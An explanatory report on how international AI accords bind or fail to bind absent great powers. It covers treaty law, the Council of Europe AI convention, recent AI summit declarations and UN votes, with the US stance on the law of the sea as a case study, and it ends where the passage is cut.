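# Absent great powers and global AI accords: joining late, staying bound and the spoiler problem

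## What does it mean for a state to be bound?

Governments have begun to make international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), and most lack the United States, China or both. Some are treaties, which are written agreements between states that are binding in international law. Others are political declarations, which are joint statements that governments endorse without taking on a legal duty. The word "accord" covers both kinds. Many accords lack a great power, a state with so much influence in a field that agreements on it depend heavily on what that state does. Can the absent power join later, and would anything then bind it?

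Suppose twenty states negotiate an AI treaty without a great power, and three years later that power's president signs it. The signature may change very little. Most modern treaties also require ratification, by which a state formally consents to be bound, as Mulligan (2023) notes in *International Law and Agreements*, a survey written for the US Congress. Until the state ratifies, it has almost no obligations under the treaty, its courts have no new rule to apply, and its companies can carry on as before. A political declaration would need no ratification and create no legal duty. Governments still go to some trouble to obtain such signatures, so they presumably expect them to have some effect.

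A holdout is a state that stays out of an agreement that others want it to join. A latecomer is a state that joins after the others have finished negotiating, or after the treaty has taken effect. A spoiler works to undermine an agreement, from outside or from within, and a state is not a spoiler just because it is absent. These are terms of political analysis. The law of treaties uses a more neutral term, "third State", for any state that is not a party to the treaty in question.

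### Bound in international law, in domestic law and in practice

A state is bound in international law when it has consented to a treaty and the treaty is in force for it. The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 26 requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party unless that state consents.

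A state is bound in domestic law when its own courts and agencies must apply the rule. Ratification sometimes has this effect automatically, but often it does not. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court described a self-executing treaty as one that "has automatic domestic effect as federal law upon ratification". Other treaty provisions generally need an act of Congress before a court can enforce them, and until then existing federal and state law still applies. According to Mulligan, lower courts have treated provisions that require federal spending as non-self-executing, and have suggested the same for provisions that create crimes or raise revenue. An AI treaty that called for criminal penalties against developers would thus almost certainly need a statute before an American prosecutor could use it. The United States would still owe its treaty obligations to other states without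 that statute, so it may be in default of them if Congress never passes one.

An agreement to protect migratory birds led to both kinds of obligation. In 1916 the United States and Great Britain signed a treaty protecting species that migrate between the United States and Canada. The treaty gave the United States a duty to Britain, but it bound hunters only through the statute Congress passed in 1918 to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld that statute in 1920 in *Missouri v. Holland*, although two lower federal courts had found similar laws from before the treaty unconstitutional.

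A state is bound in practice if it complies with a rule and would lose something significant by abandoning it. Compliance alone proves little, since a government that never wanted to do the forbidden thing gives up nothing by complying. A state that abandons a rule can lose trust, trade or influence over later rules, and no legal text determines how large that loss will be. The US Supreme Court held in 1884 that the enforcement of a treaty depends "on the interest and the honor of the governments which are parties to it". A party can break a treaty that binds it in law, and a state that never joined can follow the same rule for years because its trading partners insist on it. Lists of ratifications show which states are bound in international law, and statute books show roughly which are bound in domestic law, but judging whether a state is bound in practice requires looking at its conduct,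 especially once the rule starts to harm its interests.

### The life of a treaty

The first binding international treaty on AI is a useful example because it has stalled halfway. It is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which aims to keep the technology consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states and is separate from the European Union (EU).

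Negotiation comes first. The Framework Convention took two years to negotiate, in a committee of the Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 non-member states including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. A state that stays away at this stage gives up its say over the wording but keeps all its legal rights.

Next, the negotiators adopt the text, settling its form and content. By default, all the states that drew it up must consent. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Other states can therefore outvote a great power when a treaty is adopted, but the vote does not bind it. The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the Framework Convention in May 2024.

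The Framework Convention opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, and the first signatories included the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*. The effect of a signature depends on the treaty. Some agreements, mostly bilateral ones on routine matters, bind a state as soon as it signs. Where the treaty requires ratification, a signature confirms the text and entitles the state to go on to ratify, as the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains. Until then, the state has a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Framework Convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Signatories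 can improve their reputation by presenting themselves as supporters of binding AI rules, while the broad wording spares them any immediate change at home.

Ratification is the act by which a signatory consents to be bound. Treaties leave time between signature and ratification so that a government can win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. In the United States, the president ratifies a treaty after a two-thirds majority of the Senate consents, although people often say that the Senate ratifies it. The wait can last decades. The United States ratified the 1948 Genocide Convention in 1988 and the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992.

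A state that misses the signing period usually joins by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. Treaties are commonly open for signature only for a set period, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, so the president in the example above might be too late to sign. A state can accede only if the treaty allows it, the negotiating states agreed to allow it, or all the parties agree to it later.

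A treaty starts to bind its parties when it enters into force. Multilateral treaties commonly require a set number of ratifications first, and some require that certain kinds of state be among them. Without a clause on entry into force, a treaty takes effect only once every negotiating state has consented, so any one of them, great power or not, could hold up the rest by doing nothing. The Framework Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. Portfolio reported that in September 2026 this was still the only ratification and the treaty was not in force. The EU has thus consented to be bound by a treaty that does not yet bind anyone. It is not yet a "party" either, because lawyers reserve that word for those that have consented to a treaty that is in force for them.

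By default, a treaty takes effect for a late-joining state on the day it consents, and it does not normally apply to acts completed before then. If a company in that state trained and retired an AI model during the three years the state was outside the treaty, the treaty would ordinarily not cover that model, though it could cover one still in use.

Withdrawal is the last stage, and states do not always reach it. A party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty does not provide for withdrawal, a party has no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party that has such an implied right must give at least twelve months' notice. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the state is free of future duties, but rights and obligations that had already arisen remain. The treaty stays in force for the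 other parties. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, this is true even if their number falls below the minimum the treaty needed to take effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

The United States signed the Vienna Convention, which defines signature and ratification, on 24 April 1970, but in 2023 it had still not ratified it. President Richard Nixon had urged the Senate to consent in a message printed in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). American officials nevertheless follow most of the convention. The State Department considers many of its provisions to be customary international law, in a statement reproduced in the American Society of International Law's guide for judges, *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). Customary law consists of rules that grow out of the general and consistent practice of states acting from a sense of legal obligation,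 and it binds without any signature. American courts often rely on the convention for the same reason. Mulligan cites the testimony of Stephen Rademaker, who told a Senate committee in 2016 that the executive branch regards the convention as generally reflecting custom but that the Senate, in important respects, does not.

### Treaties and political declarations

Whether a document is binding depends on whether the governments intended to create legal obligations, not on its title. The Rio Declaration of 1992 sets out aspirations, for example, while the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. According to the United Nations guide, the governments' intention can be hard to establish. The State Department presumes that an agreement is binding unless it contains an express provision to the contrary, and looks at the negotiating history, the form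 of the document and how specific its promises are.

In the United States, the form of a commitment also determines who has a say in it, because a president can endorse a political declaration without the Senate. In all its published statements of legal authority for significant non-binding instruments up to July 2026, the State Department relied on the president's constitutional powers alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). One of those instruments is a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Since 2023 the law has required the department to report such texts to Congress, but Congress does not have to approve them. The next president can also drop a declaration without approval, and no other state could claim a breach of law.

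American practice has moved a long way in this direction. Agreements that went through the Senate make up less than 7 per cent of the country's binding international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*. Most of the rest are executive agreements, which bind the country in international law but don't need the Senate's two-thirds vote. Recent administrations have gone further and made even major arrangements non-binding, including the Iran nuclear deal, as Brookings' *The use and abuse of non-binding international agreements* describes.

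A declaration can still bind a state in practice. The Helsinki Accords, which 35 nations signed in 1975, were not legally binding, yet Mulligan counts them among the texts that carry moral and political weight. In 1969 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had complained of "commitment by accretion", in which a series of non-binding executive statements built up a sense that the nation's honour was at stake as fully as under a ratified treaty. The committee meant this as a criticism of presidents, but it is also the best argument for collecting signatures on AI declarations. However, the effect depended on repetition, so a government that stops repeating a promise can let it lapse without announcing a withdrawal.

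### Four ways to be absent

News reports tend to call a state "absent" from an accord in four quite different situations.

Some states were never invited to the talks on the Framework Convention. Fewer than sixty took part, so most governments had no say in the wording, although the treaty is open to countries outside Europe. An uninvited state has no obligations under the treaty, and it can fairly object that others wrote the rules without it.

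Other states take part in the negotiations but do not sign. They have no more legal obligations than states that were not invited, but they have helped shape the text and know the compromises behind it. This position is often temporary. Canada and Japan took part in negotiating the Framework Convention but were not among the first signatories in Vilnius. They signed on 11 February 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

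A third group of states has signed but not ratified, as the United States has with the Framework Convention. This position is the hardest for outsiders to interpret, because a government waiting for a busy legislature to vote looks the same as one that does not intend to ask for a vote. The difference may become clear only after years, or after an election.

Finally, a state may have joined and then withdrawn. Its officials know from experience how the treaty works, and it may still have obligations on matters that arose while it was a party. It remains bound by any of the treaty's rules that are also customary law. To rejoin, it has to consent again.

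## Which AI agreements exist, and who is outside them?

Of the main AI accords that governments had reached by December 2026, only the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty. The others are political declarations or resolutions of the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly can direct the UN's own work, for example by creating a panel, but its resolutions are generally only recommendations to governments.

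| Date | Accord or proposal | Legal force | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not in force as of September 2026 | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Not signed |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Non-binding | Refused | Signed | Not a signatory |
| August 2025 | Assembly resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | Directs the UN, does not bind states | Part of the consensus | Part of the consensus | Part of the consensus |
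| Late 2025 | Assembly resolution on military AI | Non-binding | Against | Neither against nor abstaining | Against |
| Late 2025 | Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command | Non-binding | Against | Not among those against | Against |
| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration on military AI | Non-binding | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not among the named signatories |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Non-binding | Signed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
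| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Non-binding | Not a first signatory | Not a first signatory | Not a first signatory |
| November 2026 | UN committee's draft resolution on the panel and the Dialogue | Draft, awaiting the full Assembly | Against | In favour | Author |
| November 2026 | UN Secretary-General's request for a risk framework | Appeal, no agreed text | No known commitment | No known commitment | No known commitment |

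None of the three powers has stayed out entirely. The United States signed in New Delhi, China signed in Paris, and Russia wrote the draft that a UN committee approved in November. However, neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of the two declarations with the most specific demands, which cover military AI and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

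### From Paris to New Delhi

The AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The United States, China and India were among the countries that agreed there to work together on the risks of frontier AI, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*.

That agreement did not last. In Paris in February 2025, 61 countries, including France, India and China, signed a joint statement on AI, but the United States and Britain refused, citing national interest and worries about regulation. *61 quốc gia ký tuyên bố chung về AI*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, lists the signatories' aims: AI should be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, while taking account of international frameworks. They also wanted AI development to be sustainable for people and the planet, and they discussed its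 energy use and effects on jobs. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the United States was still interested in international cooperation, but that any governance framework had to encourage innovation rather than hold it back.

A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi summit's declaration. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP news agency report published by Free Malaysia Today, gives 86 signatory countries, while Business Standard gives 88 countries and international organisations. The figures agree if two of the signatories were organisations. India's government delayed the declaration by a day to collect as many signatures as possible.

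The two texts cover many of the same subjects. The New Delhi signatories again took up energy use, jobs and access to AI, and again asked for secure and trustworthy systems. The texts differ mainly on the means. The New Delhi signatories recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks "that enable innovation". They called for a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. They described both the Commons and a charter on spreading access to AI resources as voluntary and non-binding, and the charter also leaves national laws untouched. This approach is close to what Vance had asked for in Paris.

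American policy changed much less. Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science and technology adviser, led the US delegation in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said the day before the declaration came out. On the same day the United States and India signed a bilateral declaration that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". A change of president may explain why the United States signed at Bletchley and refused in Paris, but it does not explain why it then signed in New Delhi, because Trump was in office both times. On this evidence, the text moved towards the American position, which hardly changed.

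This conclusion is tentative, because the Paris statement was not binding either and the United States could have signed it without taking on legal obligations. The bilateral declaration may also have made it easier to sign the host's wider one. Still, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, drew a similar conclusion from the signature. She told AFP that such wide endorsement, especially from a country that had refused to sign in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

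The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, was more hopeful. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build binding ones on top of them. The United States apparently signed because the measures were voluntary, and nothing Kratsios said in New Delhi makes it likely that the present administration would accept binding ones.

New Delhi is also an odd case of late joining, because the United States signed the new text without adding its name to the earlier Paris statement. Each summit host negotiates a new text, so a holdout can return without accepting anything it turned down before. The host gains the signature of a great power, but perhaps only by leaving out whatever kept that power away. The signature also does little to bind the United States in practice, since a government gives up almost nothing by abandoning a list of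 voluntary measures. The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, will probably produce another new text.

### Military AI and the "prisoner's dilemma"

On military AI the United States moved in the opposite direction, from leading to staying out. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits are a separate series that began in The Hague in 2023. Sterling reported for Reuters that the US government issued its own declaration there on responsible military use, which included "human accountability", and invited all states to join it. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 nations, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action".

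Only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 signed a declaration on military AI, and the United States and China did not sign, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, the Netherlands and Ukraine. They agreed on 20 principles covering human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. They also agreed to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security".

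Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In this situation from game theory, two players would both be better off if both held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the other does. Without some way to enforce a bargain, neither holds back. A government might want every army to test its AI thoroughly, but fear that its own army would fall behind if it were the only one to do so. Brekelmans said that Russia and China were moving very fast, and that this made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

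The dilemma fits binding limits better than it fits the A Coruña declaration, which had no legal force and made an exception for national security, so a signatory risked little if its rivals stayed away. Fifty of the countries present did not sign, and a race between the leading military powers can hardly explain all of those decisions. Several attendees and delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The dilemma does help explain why the absence of the two largest powers matters to signatories, which still have to plan for the armies of countries that made no commitment.

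States divide differently at the UN. In late 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. A second resolution, demanding that humans keep control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. This time Britain and France joined the United States and Russia in voting against. Britain and France both signed in A Coruña soon afterwards, so their votes may have had more to do with nuclear weapons than with AI.

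Russia's position on military AI is the plainest of the three. Its UN ambassador has said that Moscow sees no reason for additional restrictions, as 72news.ru

 reported in November 2026. The separate Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which states have extended to 2028, have not produced an agreement either.

### The scientific panel and the November vote

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which has 40 expert members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. According to a UN press release, the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, without a vote. Consensus means only that no state formally objected, so it is weak evidence that any government was enthusiastic. It was also easier to reach because the panel assesses the risks and benefits of AI but cannot make rules.

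UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. In June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

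The consensus broke in November 2026, when Russia proposed a resolution on supporting both bodies. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The resolution would affirm the UN's central role in discussions of AI, but only for non-military uses. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that it also calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes a monopoly by a few states and companies. The Assembly's Second Committee approved the draft on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with China, India and Brazil in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

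The draft passed, but reports differ on the number of abstentions. Sputnik and the Russian daily Коммерсантъ, in *Зампостпреда при ООН*, give 42. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing a UN press release. The EconoTimes article also gives 47 abstentions for a trade vote at the same meeting, so one figure may be a copying error.

The 57 states that voted against Russia's draft had different reasons. The United States said that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain objected that it lacked consensus. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador,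 Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed the Western arguments as pretexts for delay.

Some supporters had reservations too. Mexico voted in favour but asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue.

The vote is therefore a poor guide to who wants international rules on AI. Norway voted against the draft two months after helping launch a call for a new international AI institution, and the EU had welcomed the creation of the panel in 2025. The US and the EU voted the same way, but only the US rejects global governance of AI as such.

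### The Nordic call and a one-year deadline

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched that call on 21 September 2026. Its official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests. Companies should accept mandatory testing before deploying a model, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety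 and non-proliferation.

The official list has 22 names, but Finland appears twice and one signatory is the president of the European Commission, so 20 states were on it at first. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 a day later. By November the number had reached 32, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. States can join later by adding their leader's name, and a dozen did so in two months. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. Russia was also missing.

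The call creates no agency, testing regime or capability threshold, and governments would still have to negotiate these. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further at the General Assembly that month, saying that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, which would be a treaty.

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the close of the summit, he more modestly called on states "to begin discussions" on a framework, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. States could meet the second request within a year and still have no framework.

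Gill described the proposal as a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres also wants compatible national approaches rather than a single model, with independent checks on advanced AI and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend the Bridgetown summit, but there was no evidence afterwards that either government had made a commitment, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. French President Emmanuel Macron has gathered signatures from states and AI companies for a separate Paris Call for AI Security.

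### The reasons Washington and Beijing give

Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, as The Irish Times reports. Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The American side also objected to shifting responsibility onto international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, later that month, Trump said he wanted no cooperation beyond the hotline they had agreed on for high-risk AI incidents, because the United States was far ahead and "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

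If the main obstacle to joining is the American lead in AI, a future government might reconsider once the lead shrinks or the risks at home grow. An objection to international authority over AI would remain whoever is ahead, but it allows voluntary texts such as the New Delhi Declaration and narrow bilateral arrangements such as the hotline. Trump has used both arguments, and his officials have relied more on the second. Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this isolates the administration, and that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi's position.

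China presents itself as the defender of rules made at the UN. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with American support, on narrowing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, then called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". In September 2026 he asked the Security Council for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology. This was a reference to Pax Silica, the American project to make Western supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China.

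Fu's dislike of exclusive groups might partly explain why Beijing stayed out of the A Coruña declaration and the Nordic call, neither of which came from a UN body. But China signed at the Bletchley and Paris summits, which were not UN meetings either, so the content of the texts may matter more. China has signed broad statements of principle but not the more detailed principles for armies or the demand for mandatory tests of frontier models. It has backed military AI discussions inside the UN, where it can shape the outcome.

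Beijing's support for a UN framework has also required little of it so far, because no such framework exists. If negotiators worked by consensus, as Fu proposes, China, the United States or any other country could block a rule it disliked.

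## Can an agreement bind a state that never joined?

An agreement normally cannot bind a state that never joined, because of the third-state rule in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention. The commentary *Article 34* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. Lawyers often quote it in Latin as *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt*, "agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties." If sixty governments agreed by treaty to let inspectors examine every frontier model and the United States did not join, it would have no obligations under the treaty. American companies that sell in the EU would still have to follow EU rules.

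Later articles of the United Nations convention allow some exceptions. Under Article 35, an outsider can take on a duty from a treaty if the parties intended to offer it and the outsider expressly accepts it in writing. A great power could therefore accept an AI treaty's rules on reporting accidents, for example, without joining the treaty. Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule may become customary law and so apply to outsiders too, which is closer to binding a state against its will. Governments can also bind themselves by public promises, and the UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member.

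### How a treaty rule becomes custom

In the leading case, West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands disagreed over how to divide the floor of the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands relied on a 1958 convention that favoured equidistance, a boundary drawn at equal distance from each country's coast. The German coast curves inwards, so this method gave Germany a small share. Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it. Its neighbours argued that the equidistance rule bound it anyway.

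In the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, rejected the argument that the equidistance rule in the 1958 convention had become custom. The judges held that a treaty rule can become custom only if it has a "fundamentally norm-creating character", meaning it could serve as a general rule of law. They doubted that equidistance qualified, partly because the convention let states opt out of it through reservations. If a rule did qualify, very widespread participation in the treaty might be enough to make it custom, but only if it included the states "whose interests were specially affected". The 1958 convention had too few ratifications for that.

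The alternative is to look at how states behave. According to the University of Wrocław's summary of the judgment, a rule can form in a short time, but state practice during that time must be "extensive and virtually uniform". States must also act from a sense of legal obligation, so a government that tests its AI models out of prudence does not help create a legal duty to test them.

Even when a rule becomes customary law, a state can be exempt from it as a persistent objector. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on codifying international law, set out the conditions in 2018. The state must object clearly while the rule is still forming, make its objection known to other states and maintain it. A persistent objector is still bound by peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart.

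A great power is usually among the specially affected states, so its absence can prevent a custom from forming. If one forms anyway, the great power may be exempt because it objected.

### The United States and the law of the sea

The United States has accepted most of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as customary international law, though it never joined the treaty. The convention sets the limits of coastal waters, protects navigation and contains rules on fishing, research and pollution. Part XI covers mining on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, known as the Area. It declares the minerals there the "common heritage of mankind" and puts them under an International Seabed Authority.

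Negotiators adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. In his *Statement on United States Actions Concerning the Conference on the Law* (1982), President Ronald Reagan said that the states that voted no or abstained produced more than 60 per cent of the world's gross national product. He announced in July that he would not sign. He praised the parts on navigation and overflight but objected to the mining rules, which he said would deter investment, give Washington too little say, force private companies to hand over technology and offer future miners no assured access. He also objected that amendments could take effect for the United States without its approval.

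Eight months later, in a statement of 10 March 1983 (Reagan Library, 1983), Reagan promised that the United States would act in accordance with the convention's "balance of interests" on traditional uses of the oceans. It would respect other states' rights in their coastal waters as long as they respected American rights there. He also proclaimed an exclusive economic zone of 200 nautical miles, in which the United States alone controls the natural resources. But he said seabed mining remained "a lawful exercise of the freedom of the high seas". Four years later, *Statement by Expert Panel* (1987), by a panel of American lawyers, described this policy as accepting the convention's rules as customary law in everything except deep seabed mining.

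The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was not yet in force in 1983, but Reagan could call much of it customary law because, as he put it, those provisions generally confirmed existing maritime law and practice. Custom worked well here because the rules were old, the practice was visible, and the United States wanted rules that suited its large navy and long coasts.

Other governments still wanted the United States to join, and they renegotiated the mining rules from 1990 to 1994. The UN General Assembly adopted the result by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994) prevails over Part XI wherever the two conflict. It removed the compulsory transfer of technology, the limits on production, and any duty of member states to fund the Authority's own mining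 company. It also reserved a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council for the state with the largest economy on the day the convention took effect, which was the United States. The seat stays reserved for the United States even if another economy overtakes it.

The negotiators had to change a treaty that many states had already ratified. Existing parties that signed the 1994 Agreement under a simplified procedure would be bound twelve months after its adoption unless they objected in writing. Any state joining the convention later accepts the revision automatically. No state can join the Agreement without also joining the convention, so the United States could not accept only the improved mining rules.

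The United States signed on 29 July 1994, and President Bill Clinton sent both texts to the Senate that October. In the meantime, it could be a provisional member of the Seabed Authority. The White House's *Joining the Law of the Sea Convention* (1998) warned senators that this membership would soon end, and it ended on 16 November 1998 (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

In 2004 the Senate's foreign relations committee voted 19 to 0 in favour of joining. Its report, *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2004), concluded that the revised rules met the American objections and that the Authority could not take substantive decisions on mining over an American objection. The second conclusion somewhat overstates American power. When a matter goes to a vote, the Agreement lets a group of four Council members block a decision by majority, so the United States would need the support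 of two of the other three. It would have more power over questions that require consensus.

The full Senate has never voted on the convention. By 2012, 34 senators had said they would oppose it, enough to block the two-thirds majority. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* set out the opponents' case that the 1994 changes had not repaired the system and that American companies did not need it. Reagan's policy may have made refusal easier. The committee noted that American law and practice were already generally compatible with the convention, so senators could vote no, or avoid voting, without giving up the navigation rules.

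### Is Washington bound by the seabed rules?

The dispute became practical in April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters. Five days later The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary under a 1980 US statute, as the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, noted in her *Statement on the US Executive Order* (2025). The company now wants to mine an area of about 65,000 square kilometres in the Pacific. Its subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga already hold exploration contracts from the Authority for part of that area, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). A federal agency expects to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the application. The mining permit would come later, according to The Metals Company's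 *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026).

The Authority's Council maintains that the common heritage principle is customary law that binds non-parties and may be a peremptory norm. *Three Legal Constraints on U.S. Unilateral Deep Sea Mining* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that thirty-nine member states and the African Group have affirmed that only the Authority has jurisdiction over the Area. The American delegation responded by repeating positions it had taken at the end of the original conference. The *USA statement for ISA Assembly July 2025* (2025) quotes the delegation's earlier description of the mining regime as "purely contractual in character" and denies that the convention can forbid mining by states outside it.

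If the principle is customary law, the United States can still claim to be a persistent objector. The 1980 statute and decades without ratification support the claim. However, a commentary published by the Centre for International Law in Singapore argues that the United States did not object persistently. The strongest evidence is from 1994, when it voted for and signed an agreement whose preamble reaffirms that the Area's resources are the common heritage of mankind. It then took part in the Authority for four years. Even the 1980 statute encouraged negotiators to give the principle a legal definition (section 1402 of the U.S. Code). The Environmental Law Institute's analysis calls the American position weak and suggests that a tribunal would probably find a violation.

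The American case is stronger on the detailed rules of Part XI than on the general principle. Since 1982 the United States has clearly opposed giving the Authority exclusive control over mining by non-parties. But neither side can settle the matter without a court ruling, and the United States has not accepted the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction since 1986.

Some duties bind a state that mines the seabed whether or not the principle of common heritage does. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law already obliges the United States to prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and assess environmental damage in advance. The convention's specific rule on mining pollution in the Area does not bind the United States, but in his view it is evidence of what due diligence requires. A treaty could thus affect a state that rejected it by helping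 to define a duty the state already has.

### Could AI rules become custom?

An AI rule would have to pass the *North Sea* test, and there is very little state practice to support one. The Council of Europe's convention has stalled, and a signatory that follows a political declaration isn't acting out of legal obligation. Few governments publish how their armies use AI, which also makes it hard for other states to recognise a practice.

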